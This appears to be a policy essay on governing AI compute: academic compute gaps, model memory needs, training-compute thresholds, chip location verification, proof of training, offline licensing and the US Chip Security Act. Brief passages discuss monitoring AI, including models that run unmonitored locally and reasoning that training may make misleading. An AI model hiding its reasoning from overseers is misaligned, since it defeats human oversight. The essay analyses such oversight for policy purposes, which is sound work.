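*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) measured an earlier version of this divide. In 2012, a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won ImageNet, a major image-recognition contest. The study used 171,394 papers to compare who published at AI conferences and at other computer science conferences before and after that year. The last column shows how much the AI conferences differed from what would be expected based on the other conferences.

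| Group | Papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The method makes it likely that the rise of deep learning caused the gap. It is less certain that computing power was the main reason, since large companies also had more data and hired away many professors. Papers are also an indirect measure of who can train a leading model.

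Saphra and colleagues argue that such gaps are often temporary. In 2005 Google moved far ahead in machine translation by training on huge amounts of text. By 2013, cheaper computing and more efficient software allowed an academic group with modest hardware to win a leading competition for translation into English. This precedent is encouraging, but it may not apply now because the computing behind leading models is growing much faster than chips improve. Universities may eventually match today's models but always remain behind the newest leading ones.

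Running a model is much easier than training it, and low precision has made it even easier. The table shows how much memory the weights of three downloadable models need.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 52 GB | 13 GB | A laptop with 24 GB |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 140 GB | 35 GB | A desktop with 64 GB |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 1,632 GB | 408 GB | Two Rubin GPUs |

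Scales for groups of numbers add about an eighth to the 4-bit figures, and caches need some room too.

Gemma 4 26B, for example, suits a small machine. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion parameters per token, or 2 gigabytes at 4 bits. Ma and Patterson list an ordinary DDR5 memory module as holding up to 64 gigabytes but supplying only 51 gigabytes a second, about a thirtieth of the bandwidth of an HBM4 stack. Two modules could therefore supply enough data for about 50 tokens a second, compared with about eight for a model of the same size that used all its parameters. Sparse models became popular in data centers, but they also suit home computers, which have plenty of memory for the price but little bandwidth.

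AI demand has made models smaller through low precision, but it has also made memory more expensive. Because of the shortage, memory costs more than quadrupled in the year to August 2026, so the memory for a 4-bit model then cost about as much as the memory for its 16-bit version had a year earlier.

Local use also remains small. At 50 tokens a second, a laptop generates about 4.3 million tokens a day. One Rubin GPU can generate that many in under seven minutes with the larger Llama 3 70B, because it serves many conversations at once. A person with a laptop can run a capable model in private, and nobody else can monitor it or switch it off, but running thousands of agents at once still takes a data center, or the money to rent part of one.

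### What regulators can measure

Many AI rules identify powerful models by the number of calculations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. At six calculations per parameter for each training token, Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

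California's threshold counts the computing used to train a model but not the computing used for inference. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is below the threshold. If extra computing during inference can make up for less training, as GATE assumes, the company could get the performance of a model well above the threshold by letting its model reason for longer. How far this works probably varies between tasks.

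Differences in numerical precision make it harder for outsiders to check how many calculations a company has run. At 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ calculations would take about 1,980 Rubin GPUs running for a year at 16 bits, but only 226 at 4 bits. An official who knew how many chips a company had, but not which format it used, could misjudge the count by a factor of nearly nine. The count may still be a fair guide to capability if models learn about as well in 4 bits as in 16.

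A data center's arithmetic capacity is also a poor guide to how many AI systems it can run, because memory bandwidth usually limits decoding, the stage when a model generates its output. The world's capacity to run agents has recently grown much faster than its arithmetic capacity, and better software could widen the gap in ways that a list of chips would not reveal.

These gaps are the reason to track AI hardware in more detail. Officials could record memory, bandwidth and the links between chips as well as arithmetic performance, use different measures for different kinds of chip, and ask how much of the hardware is in use. They would then have a better idea of how many agents a company could run and how quickly that number could grow.

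Defenders of simple thresholds reply that they work well enough for their purpose. A developer can calculate the number of operations needed to train a model in advance from the size of the model and its data, which leaves little room for dispute. Finer measures would require more confidential information and more frequent revision. The United States has changed the measures used in its export rules several times since 2022, and companies have adapted each time. A threshold also doesn't have to measure how dangerous a model is if it is only used to decide which developers must test their models and report the results.

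This reply is convincing for rules about developing new models, since the most capable ones still need very large training runs. It is much weaker for rules about use, because a company that downloads a finished model and runs 100,000 copies has a training count of zero.

Latent feedback adds so little computation that no measure of hardware would show whether a model reasons in readable text. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report opaque serial depth, which developers can calculate from a model's design before training. But the measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high score because of long sequences of very small calculations, and they regard this as a fault in their definition. It also doesn't account for whether further training has made the written reasoning misleading, so someone would still have to test that directly.

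## Where policy could change the direction of chip research

Besides measuring AI hardware, governments could try to change what kind of hardware companies invent. The most developed theory of how to do this comes from environmental economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that uses clean and dirty inputs, such as solar and coal power. As in Acemoglu's earlier model, researchers work on whatever is most profitable, and path dependence favours the technology already ahead. If dirty technology starts far enough ahead and the two inputs are substitutes, all research goes into it, and pollution eventually causes a disaster.

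A research subsidy can prevent this by moving researchers to clean technology. Once clean technology has overtaken dirty technology, working on it is profitable without the subsidy, so the government can end it. Waiting makes the subsidy more expensive, because dirty technology keeps improving. The table applies the model's formulas to a case in which dirty technology is now twice as advanced as clean technology and research improves whichever technology it targets by 10% a year. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 3, and a third of production spending goes on machines.

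| | Subsidy starts now | Subsidy starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of dirty technology | 2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Subsidy needed at first, as a share of profits from clean technology | 160% | 390% |
| Years until research stays clean without it | 8 | 13 |

The best policy in the model combines a research subsidy with a pollution tax, because the subsidy does little to reduce today's emissions. A tax alone could redirect research, but it would usually have to be higher and would cost the economy more.

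Whether a temporary subsidy is enough depends on how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. If a third of production spending goes on machines, the elasticity of substitution between the two has to be at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy still redirects research, but dirty production keeps growing, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, the only way to prevent environmental disaster is to stop economic growth.

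### Do safer chips replace less safe ones?

Solar power can replace coal power because both produce electricity. A location check is more like a filter on a power station's chimney, because it reduces the risk from an AI chip without replacing any part of it or otherwise changing how it works. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that can only cut the pollution from existing machines. In that case, the subsidy has to be permanent, and it slows growth because it draws researchers away from making the machines more productive.

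A few choices in chip design look more like the choice between solar and coal, where buyers can replace one with the other. NVIDIA's H20 was poor at training but good at decoding, and a company that only runs finished models could buy chips like it instead of general ones. A temporary subsidy for such chips might have a lasting effect, because people would write software for them and gain experience with them. That could improve safety if large training runs are the main danger, but cheap inference has its own risks, so it isn't clear that these chips are safer overall.

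The model's predictions may be too pessimistic for add-on features. Much of the cost of a security feature is in designing and testing it. Including it in the next chip may then cost little, so a single payment could have effects for years. A company might still drop the feature if it took up valuable chip area or put off customers.

### Protection that benefits other people

Differential technology development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a version of it in 2002. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in three years and the defence against it in five. Speeding up both by a year still leaves two years without a defence, while speeding up only the defence by two years closes the gap. Making AI chips faster overall speeds up both kinds of technology, so the strategy favours chip features that mainly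 help the protective ones.

Companies have little reason to pay for many of these features. If a feature adds $50 to the cost of a chip and prevents $200 of expected harm to other people, it is worth having, but a buyer who gains nothing from it will prefer a chip without it. Inventors will then work on something else, because an improvement is worth to them what buyers spend on it.

Buyers do pay for protection that benefits them. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, so AI companies want chips that keep weights secret. Since the H100, NVIDIA's data center GPUs have offered confidential computing, which hides a customer's model and data even from the company that runs the data center. These GPUs also support attestation, which uses a secret key on the chip to prove the chip's identity and show what firmware it is running. Avellar points out in *Near-Term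 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that location checks can use the attestation already on chips.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centers and could also reveal what country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

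Commercial security features don't fully meet public needs. They mostly protect a chip's user from outsiders, while a feature that checks compliance with export rules has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, who may have physical possession of it for years. Confidential computing, which protects a customer's data, can also hide that customer's misuse of AI from the cloud company.

### Chip features that policy could target

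A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that lets someone check or limit the chip's location, use or configuration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by feasibility. Most of the highly feasible ones help with monitoring or administration, while those most needed for an international treaty are still at the research stage.

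Location checks are the closest to use. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that a firmware update could be enough to add this check to existing chips.

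The method has two main gaps. A smuggler who extracts the key could put it in another device near the landmark, and a chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship, cannot respond. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, therefore recommends combining these checks with physical inspections. Inspectors would not need to see every chip. If 5% of the chips in a large data center were missing, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

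Neighbouring systems could also confirm regularly that they are still together, as in a proposal quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A smuggler would then have to move all of them together. This would reveal less about a data center's location, but it would also give officials less information.

Proving what a chip has computed is harder. A meter on the chip could count its calculations, but a count doesn't show what they were for. Under a proof-of-training scheme, a developer would save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector would then rerun a random sample of the steps between copies to see whether the declared data and code produce the declared weights. The developer would want to keep the data, code and weights secret, so researchers are also looking for ways to check a training run without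 revealing them.

Secure configuration means that a chip runs only approved firmware and keeps approved settings, such as a limit on how many other chips it can connect to. Sellers can already restrict a chip's configuration. NVIDIA's A800 and H800, for example, had slower links than the chips they were based on. But it is difficult to stop a determined owner from undoing the restriction.

Offline licensing would go further by giving each chip a budget of calculations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that shut down or slow severely when the budget runs out, unless an authority renews it. A Rubin chip would take nearly nine times as long to use up the same budget at 16-bit precision as at 4-bit, so the licence would have to specify the precision.

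| Feature | What it would show or control | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | Roughly where a working chip is | About a year from use |
| On-chip metering | How many calculations a chip has done | Research |
| Proof of training | Whether a training run matched its description | Research |
| Offline licensing | How much a chip can do without new permission | Research |

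### Grants, purchases and standards

Public grants suit features that companies have no commercial reason to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends investing in four: metering, proof of training, licensing built into hardware, and a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A FlexHEG places a secure processor beside the AI chip to check claims about the chip's use. Governments cannot afford to redirect chip research as a whole through grants. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $11 billion for research over five years, while NVIDIA alone spent $18.5 billion in its 2026 financial year. But a small grant can matter a lot in a field that has little other money. Even then, a working prototype won't reach data centers unless someone wants to buy it.

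Governments can solve that problem by promising to buy. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, provided the vaccines met certain requirements. If a chip security feature cost $30 million to design, a government could cover that cost by agreeing to buy 10,000 chips with the feature and pay $3,000 extra for each. The extra $3,000 is about a tenth of what an H100 cost in 2023. The company could then offer the feature to other buyers without needing to charge them for its design.

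No government seems to have made such a commitment for AI chip security. Ordinary government purchasing has had some influence. Military customers shaped early chips, and scientific laboratories still buy GPUs with 64-bit arithmetic. But governments now account for a small part of AI chip sales, and a promise to buy works only if officials can describe in advance what they want. They can't yet do that in much detail for proof of training.

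Technical standards let several companies build compatible versions of a feature and give regulators something specific to require. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip now found in most PCs, became an international standard in 2009, but the standard mattered more after Microsoft made version 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11 in 2021.

There is still no common standard for checking where AI chips are. CSET suggests that regulators let companies choose their own method for a trial period, then decide whether to require a particular one. This would avoid writing a poor method into law, but it would also give companies time to settle on the most convenient one for them.

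### The Chip Security Act and limits on demand

A legal mandate for a chip feature stops buyers from choosing a cheaper chip without it. The main example is the proposed US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether advanced chips sold abroad have reached a forbidden destination. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

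Lawmakers have changed how much choice the Chip Security Act would give companies over how to secure chips. In July, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, location checks by landmark servers, or other methods. An August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that permits location verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 again counts periodic audits as a security mechanism. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the committee voted a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers.

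On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The bill is therefore likely to become law, but it had not done so by December 5. NVIDIA moved in the same direction on November 30, when it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track chips for US government audits.

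The March text has weaknesses as a way of catching smugglers. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a company could move incriminating items off-site before inspectors arrive. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to act.

The bill has a different weakness as a way to redirect research, because its main requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. That protects companies from requirements they cannot meet, but it also lets them comply using existing technology. The bill would therefore do more to spread location checks than to encourage new inventions, unless the Commerce Department later raised the requirements.

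Governments could instead use market access as a reward. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting companies sell more chips in allied and neutral countries if the chips have features that reduce misuse. It cites a BIS scheme for approved foreign buyers, whose authorisation depended on being able to show that chips had stayed in the intended country. BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China already sets other conditions, such as independent tests of samples. But companies lose the incentive to add the features if officials later allow the same sales without them.

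A tax can change the amount of AI computing or its direction. If every AI chip carried the same percentage tax, companies would buy fewer, and AI would attract less research, but the balance between features might hardly change. If a $3,000 tax applied only to chips without a certain security feature, buyers would prefer chips with the feature whenever it cost less than $3,000. No government seems to tax AI chips this way. A general tax would also make defensive uses of AI more expensive, and a tax in only one country could push data centers abroad.

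Export controls are the main limit on demand now in force, and they may soon become stricter. The AI Overwatch Act, which Scott also agreed to attach to the defence bill, would ban sales of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Buyers who lose access to a product may invent ways to manage without it, as Chinese companies have, so a limit can push research in a direction policymakers did not want.

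### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a security mechanism can itself create a vulnerability. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. A researcher soon found a way around the part that gave officials access, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area.

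This is a good reply for location checks, because a chip that only signs a number doesn't give anyone control over it. It doesn't help offline licensing, which exists to let an authority stop a chip. Someone who stole the authority's key could remove the limits on every chip, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down hospitals' AI systems along with everyone else's. Foreign governments also have to trust the manufacturer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a country may fear another has secretly built in a way to extract the keys.

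Privacy is less of a problem for location checks, which show where a chip is but not what it is doing. CSET recommends that an independent organisation run the servers, rather than the government or a chip company with its own interests. But the lack of detail is also a weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check can't tell these apart, so it helps against smuggling but not against misuse of rented chips, which needs separate rules and records.

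Estimates of the cost of location verification differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank that supports the idea, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and says the shortcomings of location verification have had too little attention. Either way, the servers should be cheap compared with a single large data center. A shortage of staff to follow up suspicious results may be the tighter limit, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

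In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. NVIDIA's later decision on Fleet Intelligence fits Foster's account, though Fleet Intelligence tracks cooperative customers, which is much easier than catching smugglers.

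Lost sales are a real risk, but probably mostly outside China. The best chips are already restricted in China, and NVIDIA earned only about 2% of its revenue there last quarter. Customers in other countries might choose a Chinese supplier if they thought American chips spied on them. A rival government can easily use this fear, as China's internet regulator did in July 2025 when it summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20. CAIS Action Fund argues that checks would increase sales overall, because officials could approve more exports if they knew where the chips ended up. That depends on officials approving more exports, which the bill doesn't require.

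### When each intervention takes effect

A policy works sooner if it acts later in a chip's life, but it then has less influence on what the chip can do.

| Stage | Typical time before chips are in use | Policies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Several years | Grants |
| Design | Two years or more | Promises to buy, standards, mandates announced early |
| Manufacturing | About a year or less | Limits on equipment or output |
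| Sale and installation | Weeks to months | Export conditions, taxes, registration |
| Use | None | Firmware updates, inspections, licence renewals |

If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, the Commerce Department could wait until December 2027 to impose its requirement. If a company started designing a new hardware feature only then, chips with that feature would probably not be in data centers before 2030. Location checks in firmware could be in use within months of the requirement, which is a strong reason to start with them, even though new hardware would be harder to cheat.

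New hardware also takes time to replace old hardware. If nobody retires any chips and the world's stock grows g-fold in a year, the share with a feature that every new chip has will be

1 − 1/g

If the stock of AI chips tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, two thirds of it would have the required feature a year after a mandate took effect. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold, a third would. A mandate during a boom therefore covers most of the world's AI computing quickly. If officials miss the boom, a large stock of unprotected chips stays in use for years. They could try to add features to those chips later, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that they would first have to find them.

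### Acting on demand or on supply

Government purchases, taxes, mandates and export conditions affect demand by changing how much companies can expect to earn from a chip feature. Grants and limits on manufacturing equipment affect supply by changing how much it costs to invent or produce a technology.

Demand-side action has the advantage of scale. If 1% of NVIDIA's revenue depended on a security feature, the company would have about $4.6 billion a year at stake, far more than the feature would probably cost to design. The government would not have to spend that money or choose the engineering solution. Mandates and export conditions are therefore the cheapest way to get features that engineers already know how to build.

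Supply-side action makes more sense when nobody knows how to build the feature. A promise of higher sales can't guarantee that proof of training will work by a certain date, and if the problem is very hard, a company may lobby against the rule instead of trying to solve it. Funders can support several approaches at once and publish the results. In the short run, though, experienced chip engineers are scarce, so a grant may only move them from one security project to another.

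Limits on chipmaking equipment mostly change how many chips a country can make. The MATCH Act, the third chip bill that Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill, would restrict China's access to machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give other governments 150 days to align their controls. Such limits are easier to enforce than rules on millions of chips, because few companies make the machines, but they don't make any chip safer.

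American demand-side rules also have little effect on companies that sell only inside China. Huawei has no reason to add a location check to satisfy the Commerce Department, and as China's own chips improve, more of the world's AI computing may fall outside American export conditions. An agreement between the two countries would need chip features that both sides trust, and most of those are still at the research stage.
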